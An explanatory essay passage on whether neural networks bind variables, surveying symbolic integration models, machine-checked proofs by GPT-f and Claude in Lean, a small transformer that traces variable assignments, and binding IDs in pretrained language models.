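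Pretraining on human language does not remove the failure to generalise between forward and backward problems. In *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned mBART, a translation model with about 610 million parameters, on a million of these integrals. With one guess per problem, it solved 92.2 per cent of backward problems. A model like Lample and Charton's, enlarged to a similar size and trained from scratch on the same examples, solved 83.4 per cent. But mBART solved only 7.3 per cent of backward problems after training on forward data alone, and only 12.8 per cent of forward problems after training on backward data alone. The model without pretraining scored 6.9 and 9.3 per cent on the same tests.

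### Different numbers

Piotrowski and colleagues also looked for overlap between Lample and Charton's training and test sets. Ignoring the values and signs of constants, they found that about three quarters of the by-parts test problems also occurred in the training data, as did 65 per cent of the forward problems and 25 per cent of the backward ones. This overlap can't fully explain the high scores, since the model did best on the backward problems, where the overlap was smallest. But it does raise the question of whether the model can handle a familiar problem with new numbers.

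Welleck, West and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, answered it with the published model trained on all three kinds of data. They took simple functions and drew k and m at random from a range up to 100, which contains over 99 per cent of the positive whole numbers in the training data. The table gives the share of problems the model got *wrong*.

| Function | Correct integral | One guess | 50 guesses |
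|---|---|---|---|
| k·ln(mx) | k·x·(ln(mx) − 1) | 0% | 0% |
| k·x | (k/2)·x² | 0% | 0% |
| k·x⁴² | (k/43)·x⁴³ | 45.5% | 0% |
| k·cos(mx) | (k/m)·sin(mx) | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| k·exp(mx) | (k/m)·exp(mx) | 30.3% | 15.4% |

The best evidence that this model binds variables is its performance on logarithms. To integrate k·ln(mx), it has to copy k to one place and m to another, and it did so for all 1,000 pairs of numbers. When the numbers were much larger, it still did well on logarithms, but its failure rate on exponential and trigonometric functions rose towards 100 per cent.

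Arithmetic alone does not seem to explain the other failures. To match the form of the training answers, the model has to reduce the fraction k/m to lowest terms, and it did so for 30 cos(39x), giving (10/13) sin(39x). For 17 cos(83x), the fraction 17/83 is already in lowest terms, so the model only had to put 17 over 83, but it wrote (1/17) sin(83x), with the 17 in the denominator. It also integrated 26x⁴² correctly but gave 8x⁴³ for 88x⁴², where the answer is (88/43)x⁴³. Perhaps the model copies numbers reliably when the answer always has the same form, as with logarithms, and less reliably when it first has to work out whether two numbers share a factor.

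The model had even more trouble with sums, although integrating a sum only requires integrating each term and adding the results. It integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly on their own, but gave x²⁰⁵/205 for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴. Because those exponents are unusually large for the training data, Welleck and colleagues also tested sums of short validation problems that the model had solved individually. With one guess, it failed on 15.0 per cent of sums of two such problems and 79.2 per cent of sums of four. With 50 guesses, it still failed on 52.5 per cent of the sums of four.

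They also wrote a search program that repeatedly alters problems and keeps the ones the model gets wrong. One of these problems was to integrate the constant function −104. The integral is −104x, but the model produced a long expression that simplifies to −48x − 625.

More searching would not have helped much, because the model rated its own answer above the correct one in 91.6 per cent of its first-guess errors on forward problems. In tests with 500 candidates, when the top answer was wrong and a correct one was further down the list, the model gave the top answer an average probability of about 0.92.

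Welleck and colleagues point out that the training data contain any one type of problem, such as k·cos(mx), only sparsely. A model that gets about 70 per cent of these right at the first attempt is therefore probably using some method that carries over to new numbers, rather than recalling answers from training. However, Marcus asks for operations that work "independently of experience", and a model that integrates 26x⁴² but not 88x⁴² doesn't have a reliable operation of this kind for powers of x.

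### Symbols outside and inside

Even perfect scores would leave room for the doubt that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues raised in their paper on T5. The model's input and output are symbols, but the processing in between could take any form. Lample and Charton encoded the problem as a prefix sequence, which the network first turns into vectors.

One answer is that what happens inside the model doesn't matter if its outputs follow the rule for every input. On this view, the logarithm results count in the model's favour and the sums count against it, whatever its vectors look like. This is reasonable for someone who wants to use the model, but it doesn't explain how the model works or when it will fail.

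Lample and Charton do report one sign that the model represents more than the written form of an expression. For one differential equation, its ten most probable answers were all correct but looked quite different. Two of them were

9√x / (√(c + 2x) · √(log x))   and   9 / √(c·log(x)/x + 2·log x),

which are the same function. They had not trained the model to produce equivalent expressions, and they call this ability "very intriguing". It is one example, though, and a model could also have picked up common ways of rewriting roots and fractions from its training data.

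Lample and Charton measured only the model's answers, and causal intervention would be a better test. Researchers could copy activations from one arcsin problem into another that has a different polynomial for u. If the answer changed to the arcsin of the first problem's polynomial, and the same components also carried u in problems about logarithms or exponentials, that would be good evidence for a slot that can hold any expression.

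### Networks that guide algebra software

Few researchers have since tried to replace algebra software in this way, mainly because people use it for its exact answers and even an excellent network is sometimes wrong. Shafiq and colleagues reviewed 76 studies of machine learning in computer algebra and found that networks replace the algorithm entirely in only two tasks, integration and computing Gröbner bases. A Gröbner basis is a simpler set of polynomials that can stand in for a given set.

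In most of the studies, a network instead makes choices for a conventional program. The algebra system Maple, for example, has 12 methods of integration and tries them in a fixed order. Rashid Barket and colleagues trained networks to pick the method that will give the shortest answer. In *AlphaIntegrator* (2024), a transformer chooses each integration step and the part of the expression to apply it to, and a symbolic engine carries out the step. Its training problems came from about five million random formulas generated with Lample and Charton's method. Systems that write mathematical proofs for a computer to check divide the work similarly.

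With this division of labor, a bad choice by the network wastes time but doesn't produce a wrong integral. However, the binding then happens outside the network, as it does when an interpreter runs a Python program written by a model.

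## Proofs written by language models and checked by computer

Formal proofs contain many variables that receive values, unlike Lample and Charton's integrals, which contain a single variable, x, that never does. To use a theorem about all numbers, a proof has to specify a particular number, which then replaces the theorem's variable wherever it occurs. Almost every step therefore tests the handling of variables, and a program called a proof checker verifies that the result is what the proof requires.

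### Bound variables and capture

In the true statement "for every whole number x there is a y greater than x", "for every" and "there is" are *quantifiers*. The variables they introduce, x and y, are *bound variables*. "Bound" here means that a quantifier governs the variable, not that the variable has a value. Changing the letters doesn't change the meaning, so "for every whole number a there is a b greater than a" is the same statement. A variable that no quantifier governs is *free*.

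*Substitution* puts a term in place of a variable. In the statement "there is a y greater than x", putting 7 for x gives "there is a y greater than 7", which is true. But if the proof already has a number called y and we want to apply the statement to it, putting y for x gives "there is a y greater than y", which is false. The y we put in was free, and the quantifier "there is a y" has *captured* it. *The Formalization of two Computational Models in Dafny* describes the standard remedy, which is to first rename the bound variable to a letter that occurs in neither the statement nor the term. The result is then "there is a z greater than y".

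The Dafny paper (2026) is about functions in programs, which bind variables in the same way. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025) gives the usual example, a function that takes x and returns y. Replacing y with x without first renaming the function's own x turns it into a function that returns its input. GHC, a Haskell compiler, guards against this by keeping a list of the variables in use and checking it before each substitution.

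Lean, the proof checker behind the largest recent proofs, avoids capture by not relying on names. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as a term of that type, which a trusted core program, the kernel, checks. Inside Lean, a bound variable is a number that counts outwards to its quantifier, starting with 0 for the nearest:

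```
for every x there is a y greater than x     ∀ ∃ (0 > 1)
the same, applied to a number called y      ∃ (0 > y)
there is a y greater than y                 ∃ (0 > 0)
```

If a proof uses the second line where the third is required, Lean reports a type mismatch. If the proof uses y without introducing it, Lean reports an unknown identifier. Lean is designed so that consistently renaming bound variables doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. A language model has no such guarantee, because it reads and writes the variable names themselves.

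### GPT-f

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presented GPT-f, a GPT-style transformer that writes proofs in a language called Metamath. Every proof step in Metamath is a substitution. At each step, GPT-f had to write out an earlier theorem and then the term to substitute for each of the theorem's variables.

A proof of 3 + 2 = 5, for example, can use the theorem "if A = B and B = C, then A = C". The goal determines that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but not what B is. Choosing 17 for B is legal, but the proof would then need 3 + 2 = 17, which is false. Choosing 4 + 1 leaves two new goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5.

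The letters often clash. In one training example, from Metamath's library of about 38,000 proofs, both the goal and the theorem contain an A:

```
goal:        ⋃⋃A⁻¹ = dom A ∪ ran A
theorem:     if A = B and C = B, then A = C
put for A:   ⋃⋃A⁻¹
put for B:   ran A⁻¹ ∪ dom A⁻¹
put for C:   dom A ∪ ran A
```

The set theory doesn't matter here. In the third line, the first A is the theorem's variable and the second A belongs to the goal. A model that gave each letter one fixed meaning would have trouble writing that line.

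GPT-f also produced terms that did not appear in the goal. It proved that if n and (n + 1)/2 are natural numbers, there is a natural number m with n = 2m + 1. The proof required a value for the bound variable m, and GPT-f supplied (n − 1)/2. Polu and Sutskever attribute the term it supplied in another proof to a library theorem that the model had memorised, so not every good substitution is evidence of a general method.

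GPT-f did only part of the binding. It chose the value of each variable, and the checker then made the substitutions and returned the new goals in full. Each goal contained everything needed for the next step, so the model never had to remember an earlier substitution or follow a chain of assignments.

### Size, pretraining and search

A version of GPT-f with about 700 million parameters, roughly half as many as the full GPT-2, proved 56.22 per cent of about 1,000 held-out theorems. The best earlier system, MetaGen-IL, proved 21.16 per cent. The next table compares versions of GPT-f on a separate validation set, with four searches per theorem. The last column shows results after training on mathematics papers and a question-and-answer site as well as code.

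| Parameters | No pretraining | Web text | Web text, then code | Web text, then code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 28.96% | 32.34% | 33.61% | 34.79% |
| 400 million | 30.23% | – | – | 39.94% |
| 700 million | 31.58% | 39.61% | 41.55% | 42.56% |
| 1.5 billion | – | – | – | 42.39% |

Without pretraining, more than quadrupling the model's size added less than three points. With pretraining on mathematics, the same increase added nearly eight, but doubling the size again added nothing. Polu and Sutskever suggest that the small set of Metamath proofs may have limited the largest model. Ordinary web text contains almost no Metamath, yet pretraining on it improved the 700-million-parameter model by eight points. The model therefore learned something from predicting ordinary text that was useful for proofs, though it may have been knowledge of syntax as much as of variables.

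Running more searches per theorem helped even more. An improved 700-million-parameter model, which had also trained on the results of its own searches, proved 42.90 per cent of the validation theorems with two searches each and 56.50 per cent with 32.

A smaller test gives the best evidence that the model learned a rule that carries over to new values. Without added examples, the 160-million-parameter model proved 13 per cent of a set of nine-digit additions. After Polu and Sutskever added 100 proofs of such sums to its training data, it proved 78 per cent. With numbers that long, the test sums were almost certainly new, so the model must have learned to apply the same theorems to different digits.

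Polu and Sutskever also observed that when they used GPT-f as an assistant, it generally chose the right theorem even when it made a mistake, and people could often easily repair its substitutions. They give no figures, but one would expect this pattern from a model that is better at recognising which theorem fits than at filling in its variables. However, filling them in can require inventing a term, which is harder than tracking one.

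### Two very long proofs from 2026

Six years later, language models were writing much longer Lean proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by its model Claude. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, so the mathematical ideas were not new, but nobody had put the whole argument into a form a computer could check.

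Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a second run with a newer model. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports an even longer proof, which establishes the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
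|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | a seventh as long | 43.1 million lines |
| Human part | one-line statement of the goal, occasional advice on priorities | 60 statements to prove, definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run | direction by engineers and mathematicians |

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors to the group theory project and reports that the agents started from a blueprint. The project also exposed errors in the published mathematics. In some of these, human mathematicians had lost track of what a variable may stand for and dropped a hypothesis, so the theorem was stated for more cases than its proof covered.

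A proof of this length applies theorems to particular terms many times, and Lean rejects any application whose terms don't fit. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* also reports that a second, independently written kernel accepted every part of the first proof. GPT-2's answers were often the right kind of word with the wrong content, and a system that could do no better would not have finished such a proof.

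### The model's share

But a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts. As with repeated prompts to GPT-3, enough tries make a success likely. A model that gets a substitution right one time in ten has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one correct proposal among 32. GPT-f made 32 proposals for each goal, and its final test allowed up to 256 goals per search and 32 searches per theorem, for a maximum of 262,144 proposals.

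This objection is right about what a finished proof can establish, but filtering alone does not explain where the term (n − 1)/2 came from. The checker does not generate terms, and random strings would almost never contain this one. The proof therefore shows that the model proposed it often enough for the search to find it, but not how often.

A system can even have a kind of invariance that its model lacks. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, found that provers may solve one version of a theorem almost every time and an equivalent version hardly ever. They improved on this by spreading the attempts over several equivalent versions and keeping any proof that Lean accepted. With enough attempts, their method solves equivalent statements equally often, although the model is unchanged.

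In the Fermat project, the surrounding system also did much of the tracking. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how statements depend on each other and which ones still need a proof. In the second run, Martin's team replaced Prove2Me with a general-purpose database in which the agents kept their own records. The database gave the agents less help, but the memory was still outside the network, as it is when a model stores intermediate results in its own text.

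Lean rejects invalid proofs, so no false lemma can end up in a finished proof, but it cannot detect that a statement is false before someone tries to prove it. Some errors therefore go unnoticed for a while. One lemma in the first run allowed any isomorphism (a reversible map), when the argument only worked for those that respect addition. It also relied on a cancellation that is not generally valid. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so equal doubles don't imply equal numbers. Lean did not expose the error. A Claude agent had passed the lemma, and found its mistake only after a second agent objected.

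### Errors in first attempts

To measure the model's own contribution, one would count the scope and substitution errors in proofs it writes before any checker or other agent responds. In one file from Anthropic's record of the Fermat run, Claude used the name Gamma, which two different things in Lean's library share, and Lean reported an ambiguous term. Claude worked out the cause and decided to write the full name. The platform accepted another proof, 7,300 lines long, at the first submission, but an agent can compile drafts before it submits, so Lean may already have caught errors in it. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the record, so they can't give an error rate.

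The closest published figures are breakdowns of the errors in failed attempts. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) looked at theorems from software projects that Gemini 3 Pro never managed to prove, even with a chance to repair its proofs. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) had models translate mathematical statements into Lean. *Towards Advanced Mathematical Reasoning for LLMs via First-Order Logic Theorem Proving* (2025) counted errors in proofs by a system built on the older Claude 3.5. The table gives each error type's share of the failures or, for Claude 3.5, of the listed errors.

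| Source | Model | Unknown identifier | Type mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriSoftBench* | Gemini 3 Pro | 49% | 11–15% |
| *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, ProofNet# dataset | GPT-5.4 | 34% | – |
| The same, miniF2F dataset | GPT-5.4 | 10% | – |
| *Towards Advanced Mathematical Reasoning for LLMs via First-Order Logic Theorem Proving* | Claude 3.5 | 27% | 45% |

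Most unknown-identifier errors seem to come from library names that don't exist, such as SimpleGroup where Lean has IsSimpleGroup, so they reflect failures of memory rather than of binding. Variable capture would usually cause a type mismatch, but so would many unrelated mistakes. *MathAdv* (2026) describes failed proofs that begin with a reasonable idea and then break on a missing step, an unsuitable command or a nonexistent lemma. It does not list confused variables among the main causes, which is mildly encouraging. It would be more useful to count unknown library names and unknown local variables separately, and the error messages already contain the names needed to do that.

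A renaming experiment by Li (2026), reported in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, comes closer to isolating what the model itself can do. Li took 68 elementary theorems about natural numbers and replaced the names of definitions, operators, axioms and earlier theorems with increasingly random strings. Each model wrote complete proofs without feedback from Lean. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer theorems when the names changed. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which reason at length before answering, showed no significant drop. All five models took longer when the names changed.

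Li's conclusion that the three reasoning models kept the same accuracy is a little strong, because a test on 68 theorems can miss a modest decline. Still, the result suggests that these models can work from definitions in the prompt without familiar names. It is weaker evidence about variable capture, because Li gave different things different names.

A direct test of variable capture would use the same name for two different variables. A researcher could give a model without access to a checker the statement "for every x there is a y greater than x" and a number called y, then ask what follows for that number. The control would ask the same question with the number called n. If the model made more mistakes with y, the difference in error rates would measure how often the shared name misleads it.

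## A small transformer trained to follow variable assignments

It is hard to tell how the models that write Lean proofs learned to handle variables, because they were trained on so much text and work with so much other software. Wu and colleagues avoided both problems by training a small transformer from scratch, only on short programs. They examined it at many points during training to see when and how it began to follow chains of assignments.

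Each program has 16 assignments and a final line such as `#z:`, which asks for the value of z. The variables are lower-case letters and the values are single digits. A shortened program might look like this:

```
a=3
b=8
q=b
d=a
z=q
#z:
```

Finding the answer takes three hops, from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8. The lines for a and d form a distractor chain. In the full programs, distractors can also branch off the chain that leads to the answer, as a line `k=q` would here. Equal numbers of questions require one, two, three and four hops. Training used 450,000 programs, and the final test used 49,000 others.

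The model resembles GPT-2, with 12 layers of 8 attention heads, but has only 37.8 million parameters, about a third as many as GPT-2 small. Each token is a single character, and the model learns by ordinary next-token prediction. Of the roughly 70 characters in a program, only the answer at the end requires the model to find a variable's value.

### From guessing to following the chain

Accuracy on the test programs rose in two jumps, with a long plateau between them.

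| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answers with a digit, but does little better than guessing |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Takes the number from line 1, or from line 2 if there is one |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

The shortcut on the plateau works because of how the program generator builds chains. Line 1 always contains a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to. Each later line has a 70 per cent chance of referring to an earlier variable instead of getting a number, so line 2 usually copies line 1. The generator also weights each chain by the cube of its length, so a chain of three assignments is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. A chain that starts on line 1 therefore tends to become the longest early and remain so. The generator uses the same weights to pick the variable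 in the question.

On the plateau, the model answered correctly for over 90 per cent of programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65 per cent of those with the answer on line 2. It learned one-hop questions more slowly, because the number that answers them can be on any line.

The cubes were meant to block a different shortcut. In early experiments with simpler programs, models did well without binding variables. For example, if a program has only one long chain, a model can return the number at its root. Wu and colleagues therefore made the generator produce several long chains per program, and the weights they used to do this also gave line 1 its advantage.

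Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases. Another model's training data left out a tenth of the possible pairs of letters and digits, and that model did about as well as the original on a test that included them. A table of links between particular letters and digits could not do that. But the model had seen every letter and every digit in other pairs, so it was generalising within what Marcus calls the training space.

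### Following the 8 through the layers

Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out how the trained model works. For the program above, this means running the model on a version with another number, say 6, in place of the 8, then copying vectors from that run into the original run, one position and layer at a time. If copying a vector makes the model answer 6, the value is held at that position and layer.

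In a program that contains `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, the positions that mattered were on the right of the equals signs: the 8, the b in `q = b` and the q in `z = q`. The value then moved to the z and the colon in the last line. In programs with the answer after line 2, swapping the output of single heads showed which heads move the value. "Head 6.5" means head 5 in layer 6.

| Where the value goes | Main heads |
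|---|---|
| From the 8 to the b in `q=b` | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| On to the q in `z=q`, and further along longer chains | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| To the colon, where the model answers | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in two successive hops. This is modest evidence that the model learned a general procedure, because we would expect a different head for each hop if it had learned them as separate patterns.

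The model passes the value along in program order, from the number towards the question. At `q=b`, it looks up b and stores 8 before the question appears. A conventional computer does much the same when it runs `y = x`, copying the contents of one memory cell into another.

### The residual stream as addressable memory

If the position of the b in `q=b` holds an 8, it must also record that this is the value of q, so that the model can retrieve it at the line `z=q`. Wu and colleagues looked for names and values in different parts of the residual stream. They first reduced its 512 dimensions to 256 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They then used simple classifiers to select the 10 directions that best predicted the number and the 26 that best predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between programs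 had the intended effect in 92.17 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08 per cent.

Based on this evidence, they describe the residual stream as an addressable memory. The right-hand position of each line works like a memory cell, with the variable name as its address and the number as its content. Attention heads find a cell by matching the name, whereas a computer uses a numerical address.

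In Smolensky's terms, the role and the filler sit side by side in one vector, without an outer product. This works because each binding has its own position in the text, so the 8 and the 3 don't need to share a vector. But the memory grows with the text, and a later line cannot overwrite an earlier cell.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs for the answer, which is hard to accept on their evidence. Linear classifiers could not recover the values of all variables from the vector at the newline character ending each line, and the best one got 30.87 per cent of the assigned values right. But in the interventions, the values were at the character before the newline.

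Information also flows only from left to right, so the model's activity at `q=b` is the same whichever variable the last line asks about. The weak classifier results suggest that no single vector contains a full table of variables, as one would expect if the table is spread over the lines.

### What remains of the shortcut

The finished model still uses the line-1 shortcut. When a question needs two or more hops and its answer is on line 1, the first layer moves the number to the final colon without following the chain. Replacing the vector at the colon in layer 2 changed the answer in over 80 per cent of programs with the answer on line 1. The line-2 shortcut mattered only early in training.

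A model that always answered from line 1 could not reach 99.9 per cent accuracy, and Wu and colleagues say that the general mechanism overrides the shortcut when necessary. Perhaps the model defaults to the number on line 1 unless a value arriving along a chain from another line outweighs it. The model would then not need to detect that a chain leads back to line 1.

The weakness of this arrangement shows in programs of other lengths. When the answer was on line 2 or later, the model stayed accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A procedure that follows assignments should be no less accurate when the answer is on line 1. As with T5 and the flipped alphabets, a cue worked throughout training, so training did little to make the model learn the rule for those cases.

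The model trained on chains of at most four hops, but it remained highly accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer was not on the first two lines. This is good evidence that it did not simply memorise four patterns. The longest chains are less convincing. If these programs had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain left only three lines for distractors, so the model had at most four numbers to choose from. Chains of six or eight hops are a better test because they leave room for more wrong answers.

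The causal trace also doesn't fully explain how the model answers questions about four-hop programs, the hardest in its training data. In these programs, replacing the vector at right-hand positions after the second assignment in the chain no longer changed the answer. Copies of the value may reach the colon by several routes, so that changing one copy is not enough. Or the later lines may carry something other than the value, such as a label for the chain, which would stay the same when the 8 becomes a 6.

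### Does any variable get a second value?

The paper by Wu and colleagues does not discuss rebinding. Elsewhere they explain that when a variable has several assignments, anyone tracing its value should use the most recent one, but they do not say whether their training programs contain such variables. Their grammar allows any letter on the left of any line, so a program could contain both `x=5` and `x=7`, but the sample program they print with it assigns each letter only once.

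How much the model's accuracy shows about rebinding depends on which of these is typical. If the generator picks a letter at random for each line, only about one program in 400 will have 16 different letters on the left, and nearly all the others will rebind something. An accuracy of 99.9 per cent would then be strong evidence that the model can handle overwritten values. If the generator never reuses a letter, the model was never trained on rebinding. The longest test programs have 25 lines, about as many as 26 letters allow without repetition, which is a weak hint that letters are not reused. Either way, the study reports no separate results for rebound variables, so it provides little evidence about programs like the four-line one.

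The mechanism should still find the value of y in that program, because it stores the 5 for y before the 7 appears. Finding the value of x would be harder, because two cells would be named x.

### Why the general method comes late

The model stayed on its plateau for thousands of steps, although it had the capacity to do better. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) offer a theory of such delays that describes training as a competition between surface patterns, such as the placement of equals signs and semicolons, and the links between a variable's use and its definition.

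Part of the theory is that training first corrects errors in the directions where the loss curves most. Near a minimum, the gradient in any direction is roughly the curvature in that direction times the remaining distance to the minimum. If the curvature is 100 times as great in the directions that control punctuation as in other directions, the gradient there is 100 times as large for the same distance, so training corrects the punctuation first.

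The learning signal for a token's attention score is proportional to the weight the token already gets. If a semicolon's score is 5 higher than the right variable's, the variable gets less than 1 per cent of the weight, so the signal that would raise its score is weak. Zhao and Du call this effect "gradient starvation". They predict that binding will emerge suddenly, once the model has largely learned the surface patterns.

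To follow the process, they define an *alignment ratio*, which measures how closely the gradient for a head's query and key weights points in the direction that would link uses of a variable to its definition. Their three phases correspond to a low ratio, an unstable middle range and a high ratio.

The experiments tested the theory on transformers with three or four layers, using programs such as `LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1`. Blocking the gradients for the embeddings of punctuation and keywords made a model learn sooner, and adding noise to the gradients for variable names made it learn later. This supports some kind of competition, although every run used the same random seed.

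The evidence for the role of curvature is weaker. Zhao and Du measured curvature in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fully trained model, but the theory is about early training. They also trained their small models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's updates according to the size of its recent gradients. This should reduce the advantage of large gradients.

None of this confirms the phases that Wu and colleagues found. Zhao and Du cite Wu and colleagues' study as an example of late, abrupt learning but did not repeat it, and they give no numerical thresholds for their own phases. The alignment ratio was measured at seven checkpoints in Pythia-160M, a language model with public training checkpoints. It started near zero, spiked at step 5,000, fell back and rose steadily from step 20,000. The appendix defines the ratio differently, using the weights instead of their gradients, so it is unclear exactly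 what the curve shows.

The competing shortcut in Wu and colleagues' small model was also different, a number on line 1 rather than a punctuation mark. The argument about attention might still apply, because the other lines get little learning signal while the colon attends almost entirely to line 1. Measuring the attention scores and their gradients on the plateau would test this.

The order of the phases also depends on the task. The model in *Assign and Add* had two layers with one attention head each, and learned to add two numbers modulo 59 (keeping the remainder after division by 59). Either number could be written out or given by a variable, and random padding between the assignments prevented the model from relying on fixed positions. It learned addition first, then how to look up variables, and finally how to handle variables in places where they had not occurred in training. Just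 before the addition, its internal vector was nearly the same whether a number was written out or came from a variable, so the model used the same mechanism to add both.

### From the small model to language models

Marcus argued that training a network to predict the next token teaches it associations but not operations over variables. Wu and colleagues' model is a counterexample, at least for familiar symbols. It is smaller than any version of GPT-2, so a lack of parameters cannot be what prevented GPT-2 from learning to follow short chains.

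This result does not show that GPT-2 learned to do this. Wu and colleagues designed their programs so that shortcuts would fail, whereas ordinary text seldom requires following four hops through arbitrary letters. Models trained on different data can also learn different methods. *In-Context Algebra* trained transformers on arithmetic in which each symbol's meaning changes from one problem to the next. These transformers developed different mechanisms from those earlier studies had found in models whose number symbols had fixed meanings.

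Pretrained models are much worse at such chains. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, tested 13 of them on programs such as `K = apple`, `B = K`, `D = B`, with two other chains as distractors. The models could follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines with at least 80 per cent accuracy (the fractions come from interpolation). Qwen3-8B, which has about 200 times as many parameters as the small model, scored 83.5 per cent on three-line chains and 54 per cent on four-line chains. Guessing among the three nouns would give 33 per cent.

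In the small model, the value moves forward along the chain, whereas Qwen3-8B works backwards from the last line. It first traces the chain of names, starting with the nearest, and only then fetches the noun, which stays where it is until about layer 32 of 36. This late lookup could make rebinding harder, but Jin and colleagues did not test that.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) with 65,537 parameters, less than 0.01 per cent of the model's total, lets Qwen3-8B follow much longer chains. The adapter makes a simple adjustment to the vectors that enter one layer and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. On programs with two chains of 24 lines, it raised accuracy from 15.5 to 99 per cent. Mixing the lines of the two chains reduced accuracy to 76.5 per cent, so the improved model still depended partly on layout.

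The adapter processes each position separately, so the model's own attention heads must move information between lines. With the adapter, they carry a record of which chain each assignment line belongs to far beyond the three or four lines they reach without it. The model therefore does more of the tracking before the question, as the small model does, but it passes on the chain's identity rather than its value.

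Results from OLMo, a model with public training checkpoints, suggest that the adapter Jin and colleagues trained on these programs did not supply the whole ability. With an adapter trained the same way at each checkpoint, OLMo could follow about 10 lines after pretraining on 84 billion tokens and almost 24 after 336 billion. Without an adapter, it never reached two lines. Pretraining on ordinary data had built up something the adapter could use, though the model's own answers showed almost no sign of it.

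## How pretrained models link entities to their attributes

Most research on how pretrained models link entities to their attributes uses sentences rather than programs. Researchers give the model a short text that pairs several people or objects with attributes, then ask it for one of the attributes.

A model that reads "a green square and a blue circle" has to link green to the square and blue to the circle. A list of the colours and shapes is not enough, because another text may pair the same words the other way round.

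### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models mark the two words of a pair with matching *binding IDs*. Each ID is a vector that the model adds to the word's own vector:

```
at "square":  square + e₁        at "green":  green + a₁
at "circle":  circle + e₂        at "blue":   blue  + a₂
```

For pair number *k*, this gives

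entity vector = f(entity) + eₖ   and   attribute vector = g(attribute) + aₖ,

where f and g depend only on the words. The vectors e₁ and a₁ need not be equal. They only have to fit together, so that a question about the square leads from e₁ to the attribute that carries a₁. Addition is simpler than Smolensky's product of vectors, but it works only because each word has its own position. If a model added all four vectors together, it would get the same sum for a blue square and a green circle.

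Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b and texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer Bangkok. The theory predicts *factorizability*, which means that all the information about a word that the model needs to answer is stored at that word's position. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "France" with those at the first country in another text, and held the activations at later positions fixed. The model then answered that Alice lived in the capital of the other country and that Bob still lived in Bangkok.

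The theory also predicts *position independence*, meaning that the model should find an attribute by its ID wherever the attribute appears in the text. LLaMA and Pythia models apply position information in every layer, so researchers can change a word's apparent position without changing its vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people, or of the two countries, hardly changed the answers. Moving a country closer to the question made it slightly more probable, regardless of which person the question was about.

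The most direct test swaps the IDs. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the second country's vectors over 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries' contributions cancel, which leaves a₂ − a₁. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their IDs. In the example with shapes, the model should then call the square blue. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still gave the answer that fits the original text.

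| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Two exchanges cancelled out, as expected. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97 per cent or higher. The names and countries stayed the same throughout, so learned links between particular names and countries cannot explain the reversed answers.

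The IDs also don't seem to contain the relation "lives in". With three people, removing the IDs reduced accuracy to about chance. Putting back IDs from the same task raised it to 88 per cent, but IDs from texts about favourite foods worked nearly as well (80 per cent), and IDs from texts about coloured shapes reached 71 per cent. Swapping IDs also affects answers that require further reasoning. When Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-65b an extra fact, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and asked which colour Elizabeth likes, the model was right 73 to 79 per cent of the time. Swapping either set of IDs reduced this to 24 to 28 per cent.

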